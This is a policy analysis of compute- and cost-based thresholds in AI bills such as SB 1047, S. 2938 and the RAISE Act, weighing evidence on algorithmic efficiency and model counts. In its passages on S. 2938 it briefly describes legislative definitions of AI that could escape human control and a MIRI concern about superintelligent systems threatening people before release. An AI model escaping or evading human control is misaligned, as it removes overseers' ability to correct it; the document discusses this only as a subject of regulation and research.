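Companies pay very different prices for the same computation. One rents chips at the advertised rate, another gets a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it, and a third owns its data centres. SB 1047 would have valued all three companies' computation at the average market price of cloud compute, so a company could not have avoided coverage by building its own data centre or negotiating a discount.

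The bill left the estimate to the developer, who had to assess the price "reasonably". This left room for disagreement, because cloud companies charge less per hour for a long reservation than for an hour's use, and the bill did not say which prices or chips to include in the average. For a model trained with 69 million chip-hours, an average price of $1.40 an hour gives a cost of $97 million and $1.50 gives $104 million, a difference that can decide whether the model is covered.

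The definition uses the price of computing at the start of training, so a later fall in rental rates would not have removed a model from coverage. It does not fix the amount of computation at that point. A developer might plan to spend $95 million, extend the run because results were still improving, and finish at $110 million. If the run also passed 10^26 operations, the model would be covered, although the developer should have had a safety plan before training began. A cautious company would have prepared a plan for any run likely to come near the cost floor.

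The definition counts only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, not salaries or data. A company that spent $80 million on computation and $60 million on staff and data would have been below the floor. Including staff and data would better reflect what a model costs to make, but it would also require rules for dividing up the salary of an engineer who works on three models. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* from Representative Lori Trahan's office avoids that division by counting all of a company's AI spending, including development, security and evaluation.

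SB 1047's definition does not address failed training runs. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on a run, abandons it, and spends another $90 million on a second attempt. At the H100 price, the two runs together take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If the second run starts from scratch, the natural reading is that only its $90 million counts, so the model is not covered. If it continues from parameters saved during the first run, some or all of the earlier computation helped to train the finished model. Counting all of it brings the total to $150 million, and the model is covered. The Center for AI Policy's proposal comes closer to an answer because it counts only operations in the "final training run", but that phrase leaves unclear what to count when the final run builds on an earlier one.

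### Should a federal bill have a cost floor?

Neither S. 5616 nor S. 3312, the use-based bill from 2023, has a cost floor. SB 1047, a state bill, is the main example of a cost floor that applies to each model separately.

A training-cost floor is meant to keep a law aimed at the largest companies from spreading to small ones. If the cost of computation fell to a tenth of the H100 figure, a start-up or university could train a model with 10^26 operations for $14 million. S. 5616 would cover that model if it was general-purpose, even though the sponsors did not want to bar new entrants. SB 1047 would exclude it because it cost less than $100 million to train. A dollar amount also makes it easier for a small developer to tell whether the law applies, since a company that has raised $20 million knows it will not spend $100 million on one training run.

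But a lower training cost does not make a model safer. Two models trained in the same way with 5 × 10^26 operations have the same abilities even if one cost $700 million and the other $70 million, yet a law with a $100 million floor would cover only the first. Better algorithms lower the cost further by reducing the number of operations needed. If the price of an operation halves and a developer needs half as many operations to reach the same performance, a model that once cost $200 million now costs $50 million, and the law no longer covers new models of that kind.

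The leading companies have been increasing their training compute faster than chips have been getting cheaper, so their newest models would probably stay above a fixed training-cost floor. The floor would mainly exclude companies that reach the same level of ability a few years later at lower cost. If the law is meant to find out when a dangerous ability first appears, testing the leaders may be enough. If it is meant to make everyone who offers such an ability guard against misuse, the later companies matter just as much, and a fixed floor would work poorly. Congress could reduce the problem by lowering the amount on a schedule or letting an agency change it, neither of which SB 1047 did.

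A per-model floor also doesn't account for a developer's total spending. A company that spent $60 million on compute for each of two models would have spent $120 million in total, but neither model would reach SB 1047's floor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes a version of New York's RAISE Act that uses a total instead. That version applies to a company that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent over $100 million on compute for all its frontier models combined. Spending on other models does not count.

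## 2025: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and a single compute line

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets no other condition. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, two years after their framework, which had no numerical threshold. Developers of covered systems would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

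### The trigger

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Executive Order 14110 used the same number and unit.

Earlier proposals had added conditions to this number. S. 5616 also required a model to be general-purpose or to work in a sensitive field, and SB 1047 required the computing to cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on the day S. 2938 was introduced. SB 53 applies only to models with broad training data and general abilities, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*, and it imposes extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

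S. 2938 sets no criterion for capability, generality, cost or revenue. It would cover a model that only forecasts the weather, if training it took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, because the bill's definition of AI includes technology that makes "predictions". Like S. 5616, it has no lower threshold for biological models.

With a single number, nobody has to argue about whether a model is "broadly capable". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers who criticise compute thresholds, accept that the criteria must be clear and think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

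The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", but it does not specify whether to count training compute by model or by program. Suppose a company sells a program that passes each question to one of three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^25 operations. None of the models is above the threshold, but their combined total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is. A start-up whose app sends questions to another company's covered model has a better argument for being outside the bill, because nobody trained the app itself.

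S. 2938 also does not mention distillation, in which a larger model is used to train a smaller one, so it is unclear whether the larger model's operations count towards the smaller one's total. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, covers some distilled models.

### Who counts as a developer

The duties apply to any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Any one of these activities is enough. A company that buys a finished model from its developer has the same duties because it owns the model, even if it did no training. An investor who only holds shares in the developer does not own the model. In federal law "person" normally includes individuals, so an engineer who writes the model's code would also be a developer under the literal text, though a court would probably look to the employer.

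The commerce condition excludes little. The bill uses the federal firearms statute's definition of interstate commerce, which includes trade between a state and any place outside it. A foreign company that sells access to American customers would therefore fall within the definition. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research might not, unless that research contributes to products the laboratory sells.

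The definition also includes a person who acts "by taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system. But a system is advanced only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a planned model has used none before its first run starts. Taken literally, the phrase applies only when someone prepares more training for a model that is already above the threshold.

The drafters more likely meant the run that creates the system. If so, a company becomes a developer while it is still preparing, and the Energy Department can ask for its plans before the model exists. But the bill does not say what counts as a step. Reserving chips, collecting data and loading the software onto the cluster could each qualify, and they may be months apart. The bill also does not say whose estimate of the compute counts. Erben and colleagues found that a company can make a confident estimate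 only in the last days or weeks before the main run.

A company might reserve chips for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations but stop at 6 × 10^25 because the results are disappointing. Under the broader interpretation, it would have been a covered developer for months without ever having a covered system. The drafters could settle this by covering systems that a developer "reasonably expects" to train above the threshold and by specifying the step at which the duty begins.

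### What "computing power" includes

The bill defines "computing power" as the processing power and other electronic resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. But the threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the computing power a system was "trained using", so it is unclear whether operations used to test the model during development (validation) or to serve customers (inference) count towards it.

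The table applies four possible interpretations to one hypothetical model. Pre-training took 8 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning took another 1.2 × 10^25 to generate attempts and 0.5 × 10^25 to adjust the parameters. Validation took 0.4 × 10^25, and answering customers' questions took 5 × 10^25 in the first year.

| Operations that count | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and adjusting parameters in reinforcement learning | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
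| The same, plus generating attempts | 9.7 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus validation | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus a year of use by customers | 1.51 × 10^26 | Yes |

If customers' use counted toward the compute threshold, a model could become covered by being popular. Training a model with 50 billion parameters, all active, on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Running it takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^11 for each token, so its lifetime total would reach 10^26 after 910 trillion tokens. A service that handles five trillion tokens a day would reach that total in about six months. The developer would then need to comply or withdraw the model, even though it had not changed since its release.

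The best argument against this result rests on the phrase "trained using". On this reading, the definition describes a type of resource, such as chips and the machines around them, and the trigger counts only the amount of it that the developer used for training. A court would also know that 10^26 had been a measure of training since 2023, and courts often resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the person who would have to pay it.

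There is also a fairly strong argument for counting all computing power, not only training. The bill uses the term "computing power" only in the trigger, so if only training counts, the words "validate, deploy, and run" in its definition have no effect. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make words useless. But counting everything makes the word "trained" useless. This conflict suggests that the drafters took the definition from somewhere else or wrote it for a clause that they later removed.

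Computing power used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning will most likely count, since the model learns from them, while computing power used to serve customers most likely will not. Validation is harder to classify because developers use some tests to choose the next training step, which contributes to training more directly than tests used only to report a score. Congress could avoid the dispute by replacing the definition of computing power with a list of the training stages that count.

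### Superintelligence is something to study

The bill also has a capability-based definition, but coverage does not depend on it. "Artificial superintelligence" means AI that has all three of these characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can let a device or software operate autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
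- It can let a device or software match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can let a device or software potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The Energy Department would study whether AI systems might reach this point and propose ways to prevent or manage it, up to nationalisation. Only the compute threshold determines whether a developer has to take part. The bill would cover the weather model but not a system with all three characteristics whose training took 9 × 10^25 operations.

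Some press coverage mixed these up. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the covered systems as "such as those that may attain superintelligence". A developer who relied on that description might conclude that an ordinary chatbot was exempt, however much compute was used to train it.

The vagueness of this definition is a good reason to keep it out of the trigger. Words such as "potentially" and "plausibly" suit a research question, but a company facing a daily fine needs to know whether the law covers its system. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is even looser, since it includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which almost every program has done at some time. That breadth is harmless in a list of things for testers to record, but if the definition were a coverage trigger, it would apply to most software that uses AI.

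### Changing the definition

The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system by issuing a rule. The rule takes effect only if the Secretary submits it to Congress and Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Both chambers must pass the resolution and the President must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and does not limit debate, so opponents in the Senate could usually force supporters to find 60 votes.

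Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, most agency rules take effect unless Congress passes a resolution to stop them. S. 2938 would reverse this arrangement by leaving the 10^26 threshold in place until Congress acted. Congress can amend its own laws at any time without a proposal from the Secretary, but the procedure would give it a finished text written by a department that has seen the test results.

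The new text would replace the old definition, and the bill does not limit what the Energy Secretary could propose. The proposal could be a different number, a cost floor, a list of uses or a capability test. S. 5616 gave the Commerce Department a narrower role but required it to send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, whereas the Energy Secretary "may" propose a definition but is not required to.

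The case for requiring Congress's approval is that the threshold determines which companies need the government's cooperation to sell a product. Without that requirement, a new administration of either party could soon lower the threshold to 10^24 and cover many smaller companies, or raise it to 10^28 and exempt all the largest ones. Developers also benefit from a definition that does not change with each new Secretary, because they plan large training runs well ahead.

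The drawback is that changing the definition takes time. LawAI, commenting on a draft report for California, warned that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete" as computing and algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, and the rule and the vote together took two years, a model could reach that level with a quarter of the original operations by the time the new definition applied. The delay would also hurt developers of harmless models, such as the weather model, because the bill has no waiver that would let the Secretary exempt them in the meantime.

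The drafters knew that algorithms would become more efficient. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", and must update it every year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the redefinition clause as a way to keep the trigger calibrated. The clause could do that only if Congress voted on the proposals promptly, and nothing in the bill makes a prompt vote more likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so an outdated threshold would at least not last indefinitely.

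The EU's AI Act sets its line for systemic risk at 10^25 operations but allows exceptions for individual models. A developer may argue that a model above the line does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission may add a model below it. S. 2938 could have let the Secretary exempt individual models while leaving Congress in control of the line. That would reduce over-inclusion without giving the department power to regulate more companies. Letting the Secretary add models below the line would be harder to reconcile with the sponsors' evident wish to keep that power in Congress.

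### Who was above the line in late 2025

In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the sponsors refer to "the most advanced AI systems". Biometric Update likewise says the threshold is deliberately high to exclude routine commercial AI. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, names OpenAI and xAI as the kind of developers the bill would cover. None of the three articles gives compute figures for any model.

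Developers often keep those figures private, so outsiders could not make a definite list, but the cost gives a better idea of how long it would be. At the chip prices used earlier for SB 1047, 10^26 operations cost roughly $90 million to $140 million, which only a few companies could spend on one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan had counted five to ten American firms that produced frontier systems, and some of those firms' best models may have needed less than 10^26 operations.

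Coverage depends on the model, so a company with one model above the threshold would not have to submit its smaller ones. The bill makes no exception for models already on sale, and it defines "deploy" to include continuing to provide access. It has no start date, so the duties would apply from enactment. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, so developers could be required to join it before it existed.

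The Act does not exempt small developers. In 2025 the price of computation kept them below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so they hardly needed an exemption, but that protection would weaken during the programme's seven years. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $139 million at the start would cost about $12 million at the end. The minimum fine would stay at $1 million a day, so twelve days of violation would cost about as much as training the model. A small company could also be covered much sooner, without paying for 10^26 operations itself, if it "substantially modifies" someone else's model.

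The department might also struggle to find out which developers are above the threshold, because only covered developers have to provide information on request. If a company says it used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, the bill gives the Secretary no express power to demand the records that would prove or disprove it. A duty to report all training runs above, say, 5 × 10^25 operations would solve this, though it would slightly burden companies that the testing programme does not cover.

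### Too broad or too late

Most of the published criticism was aimed at the mandate. Reason quotes Dean Ball, who had co-written an argument for triggers based on the company, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The magazine argues that compliance would take time and money away from keeping America's lead in AI. It does not discuss the threshold, and it describes the bill as applying to large language models, although the definition includes any type of AI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Brad Carson, the president of ARI, welcomed the bill as a serious attempt at transparency and guardrails for developers "at the highest level". One reply to Ball is that the veto would cover only a handful of companies' largest models, not AI as a whole.

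That reply holds only while the threshold stays high compared with what ordinary companies can afford. It also leaves out the heavier consequences of crossing the threshold under S. 2938. The executive order required developers that passed 10^26 operations to file reports, while the bill bars them from releasing the model unless they join the programme and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and parameters. This places a far greater burden on the developer of a harmless model that is covered by mistake.

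Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would create a programme with the same name and similar demands. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, objects in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that government-held copies of the parameters would attract foreign hackers. Better security at the department would partly answer this objection, as would a narrower definition of covered systems, since fewer companies would have to hand over parameters.

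Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that a developer might stop training just below a compute threshold to avoid regulation, and release a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training. S. 2938 would make this tempting, because exceeding 10^26 operations by even one would bring the full set of duties. But a company competing for the lead would fall behind if it stopped there while its rivals continued. The temptation is greater for a company whose planned run would only just cross the line.

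*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a November post on the technical governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the bill as "a big step in the right direction" but says it would act too late. The post does not criticise the threshold. Its concern is that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a system or before they use it internally. It argues that a superintelligent system could threaten everyone before any customer had access to it.

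The bill partly addresses this. Every covered developer has a duty to provide information, whether or not it has released anything, and the definition of a covered developer includes people who take steps to start a training run. The department could therefore ask about a model during training or internal use, but only if it already knew about the model, and the bill does not require developers to announce one. The ban on deployment would not fill this gap, because it applies only when someone "outside the custody of the developer" gets access. The department might therefore never learn of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the company kept it for its own staff.

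## Does 10^26 pick out the dangerous models? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

S. 2938 uses training compute alone to decide which systems it covers, so it identifies dangerous systems only as well as compute predicts danger. In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended compute as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look, while Sara Hooker of Cohere thought its relation to risk was too unstable to justify a fixed threshold. Evidence since then shows fairly clearly that very capable models can fall below 10^26 operations. There is less evidence on how many models above the threshold are harmless.

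### The 2024 argument

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and also rely on them more. Researchers have measured the first relation closely enough to express it in formulas called scaling laws. The other two steps are less precise, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

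They defend the compute threshold anyway, partly because it is harder to evade than a capability test. A developer who cuts compute without finding better methods gets a weaker model.

They would also attach mostly lighter duties to this first filter, such as notifying the government and testing the model. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, though reaching that size does not imply that a platform is harmful.

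Heim and Koessler accepted that a threshold above every known model, as 10^26 was in 2024, may miss dangerous models below it. They suggested regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for better post-training, because earlier studies had found that improvements after pre-training were worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They did not expect such improvements to let a model match one several generations ahead with vastly more pre-training.

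Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss. A regulator needs to know the scale at which a model becomes able to help with a weapon, but researchers have a poor record of predicting specific abilities. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills improve erratically or seem to appear suddenly. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Hooker concludes that without a forecast of the scale at which a danger appears, nobody can justify choosing 10^26 over a number ten times larger or smaller.

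Her other objection is that cleaner data, better training methods and new model designs keep raising the ability a model can reach with a given amount of compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She also points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many.

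That comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses parameter counts instead of compute. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The standard formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, or about five times as many. The smaller model did perform better with less compute, but the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in parameters.

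Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a first filter. Both sides accept that compute is a crude measure of risk and that any threshold will need revision. Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to respond, while Hooker thought it was already changing too fast for a fixed threshold.

### How quickly the same performance gets cheaper

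Suppose developers need g times less training compute each year to reach the same performance. After t years, performance that once took 10^26 operations takes:

**10^26 ÷ g^t**

Researchers have estimated g from different kinds of data and reached very different answers.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well models predicted text from two standard collections. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering.

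Predicting text is also different from doing a useful or dangerous task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. The researchers assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score about 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They estimate that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model that is strong at coding and weak at interpreting images.

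MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. For each capability level, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

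The table applies the formula to these rates. The last column uses the H100 price from the SB 1047 example, at which 10^26 operations cost $139 million.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Cost of the two-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
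| 16 times (MIRI, median) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $540,000 |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

MIRI's rate is the most relevant to a fixed threshold, because it describes how soon a model below 10^26 could do what a covered model did earlier. It is probably also the least reliable. Some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which raises scores more than real ability. Newer models also tend to use more inference compute on each question, but the comparison counts only training compute, so gains from longer reasoning look like gains in training efficiency.

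The other estimates have weaknesses too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI models, finds that the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, who worked on some of those studies, blames a shortage of models with known training compute and an assumption in one of his own papers that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Without that assumption, the paper's rate might be as much as nine times slower. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

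One comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did substantially better than the company's older GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both used about the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

Progress may also be less steady than the formula assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. On a logarithmic scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains the study measured at 2023 levels of compute. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply an efficiency gain of 2.2 times a year for models trained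 with 10^23 operations. The experiments used at most 10^18, so this extrapolation may not hold for larger models.

If most gains come from rare changes in design, a law that lowered its threshold by the same factor every year would often lower it too much or too little. Keeping the threshold fixed is not safe either. The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023. If efficiency only doubled each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, performance that would have taken 10^26 operations then would take 1.25 × 10^25 in October 2026. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take 3.7 × 10^24.

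These rates describe performance, and danger does not necessarily increase at the same rate. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as the fastest rate at which a regulator might need to lower a threshold. The threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise, if better cyberdefences make a given level of hacking skill less harmful.

### Capable models below the threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, the training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about a thirtieth of 10^26 and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, yet V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

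V3 would also have fallen below a threshold of 10^25, so the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested would not have covered it. Its good benchmark scores show that a company could come close to the leading models with far less compute than the 10^26 threshold, though they do not prove that V3 could help build a weapon.

Two OpenAI models provide more direct evidence against the threshold. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5 was about a year of progress ahead.

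Transformer had defended compute thresholds by arguing that the most capable language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 broke that pattern among OpenAI's own models. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so the comparison rests on an outside estimate. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, which would make GPT-5 an exception.

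The same scale puts o1-mini at 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5, although Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it very unlikely that o1-mini had reached 10^26 operations. The comparison may overstate the abilities of reasoning models, because many benchmarks test mathematics, science and coding, where working through a problem at length helps most. Even so, Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would not let smaller models skip generations, and that now looks doubtful, at least in those subjects.

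### Thinking longer, copying and specialising

Reasoning models gain much of their ability from inference compute, which does not appear in the training total. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a 500-token answer takes 5 × 10^13. If the model generates five million tokens of reasoning before answering, it uses 5 × 10^17 operations, or 10,000 times as many. That is still only one two-hundred-millionth of 10^26. At the H100 price and efficiency used earlier, those operations would cost about 70 cents, although chips usually run less efficiently during inference and long texts add to the cost.

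*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could undermine compute thresholds, because it might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute until researchers found better ways to apply it. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would also make a model's coverage depend partly on how people used it. The article suggests that lawmakers might keep 10^26 for pre-training and add a smaller threshold for some systems.

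Drawing on earlier research, *Beyond Training* lists four ways around a compute threshold: inference, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model. For the last three, a law can count the earlier training towards the new model's total if the amount is known. This doesn't work for inference, because the developer does no extra training.

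Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. If that ratio held at the threshold, a company could distil a model trained with 10^26 operations into one that took 3 × 10^24. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for much larger models.

Distillation also requires a larger model to copy from. If the law covered that model, someone should already have tested it and would know roughly what the copy might do. Testing under a compute threshold could therefore still reveal a new dangerous ability, but it would not control who obtained that ability later.

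A single threshold of 10^26 will probably miss almost all specialised biological models, because they need much less compute. Heim and Koessler cite research that found AI tools for biology generally use about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. They add that data quality matters much more for these tools and that scaling laws for them are not well established.

A lower threshold for biological models has its own problems, as the executive order's figure of 10^23 operations showed. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded this threshold by a factor of six by 2024 and many others were within a factor of ten of it, but these models did not clearly present more risk than their predecessors. The threshold covered only models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", so a developer could keep such data below half of the training set and face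 only the general threshold. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, can work with biological sequences but probably would not have counted as a biological model.

### How many models are above 10^26

Over-inclusion is harder to measure because it requires knowing both which models exceed the threshold and which of those are harmless. The available forecasts address only the first question.

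Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that two publicly available models were above 10^26 operations in April 2025, and about 30 were above 10^25. To forecast the number of such models up to 2028, they assumed that the total computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They divided this training share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of training computation.

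The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The middle column is an approximation, obtained by subtracting each year's median total from the next year's.

| Year | Total above 10^26 by the end of the year | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 7 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 17 | 15 (6–29) |
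| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 23 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 34 | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is weak support, because they had used data from those years to build the method. The year 2024 is a better check because they left it out of that data. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data had 24, but Kumar and Manning had given the method the size of that year's largest model.

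The forecast could be too high if developers put more of their chips into inference and research. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved over a year with little growth in training compute, which suggests that fewer models than expected may have crossed the threshold. But the database records only notable models, so it misses some. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, though a law may cover them, and includes foreign models that no American law would reach.

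A rising count does not by itself mean that a threshold covers too many models. As methods improve, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. If models at that level turn out to be dangerous, lawmakers have good reason to cover all 81. But if testers examine the first two dozen and find nothing serious, most of the later tests will waste money, and Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold.

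Hooker gives reasons to expect a compute threshold to cover some models unnecessarily. A model that handles many languages needs extra compute for each one, so a threshold can burden a developer for serving speakers of smaller languages. A threshold also treats two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if only one has been trained to refuse to help with attacks.

### A threshold that moves with the largest model

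Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold tied to the largest existing model. Every three months, for instance, a regulator could look up the largest training run so far, and the law would cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, a number a regulator could plan its staff around. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would add about 34 models in 2028 alone.

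The drawback is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold reaches 8 × 10^26 after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, performance that initially took 5 × 10^25 operations takes only 1.4 × 10^24 by then. A new model with that performance would be below the threshold by a factor of almost 600, although it would have been exactly at the threshold two years earlier.

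A relative threshold therefore suits a law meant to find new dangers in the largest models, but not one meant to cover every model with a known dangerous ability. An exceptionally large training run by the leading company would also raise the threshold and release its rivals from coverage. Those rivals might not be able to tell whether they were covered, because the leader usually keeps its compute figure secret. The regulator would have to publish the threshold, and anyone could then use it to calculate the size of the leader's model.

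Hooker's version would cover the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with tests for the relevant risks. It could cover a small model with worrying results on biology tests, which a ranking by compute alone would miss. She compares the moving threshold to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and changes as incomes do.

Using such an index to decide which models a law covers has two weaknesses. Someone has to test a model before ranking it, so the law cannot use the index to decide who must test. The result also depends on which models are ranked. The top 5 per cent of 200 models is ten, but if developers release another 200 small models, it becomes 20. A regulator would therefore need another threshold to decide which models to rank.

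### What outsiders can measure

Anyone can estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek published the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. Developers of closed models usually publish neither, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware.

Suppose an outsider learns from a news report that a company trained its new model on 30,000 H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. The report does not include how long training took or how efficiently the chips ran. If training took 60 days at 20 per cent of top speed, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If it took 120 days at 60 per cent, the total is 1.9 × 10^26. Both totals are plausible, but only the second is above the 10^26 threshold. The outsider would also have to guess whether the company used the chips for experiments that did not contribute to the model.

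Reliable public estimates of training compute are lacking for the closed frontier models of 2026, which also weakens the evidence on efficiency. MIRI's calculation, for example, uses Epoch AI's compute estimates, and errors in those estimates for a few leading models could noticeably change the rate. To know how quickly the 10^26 threshold is becoming less useful, lawmakers would need data that mostly only the developers have.

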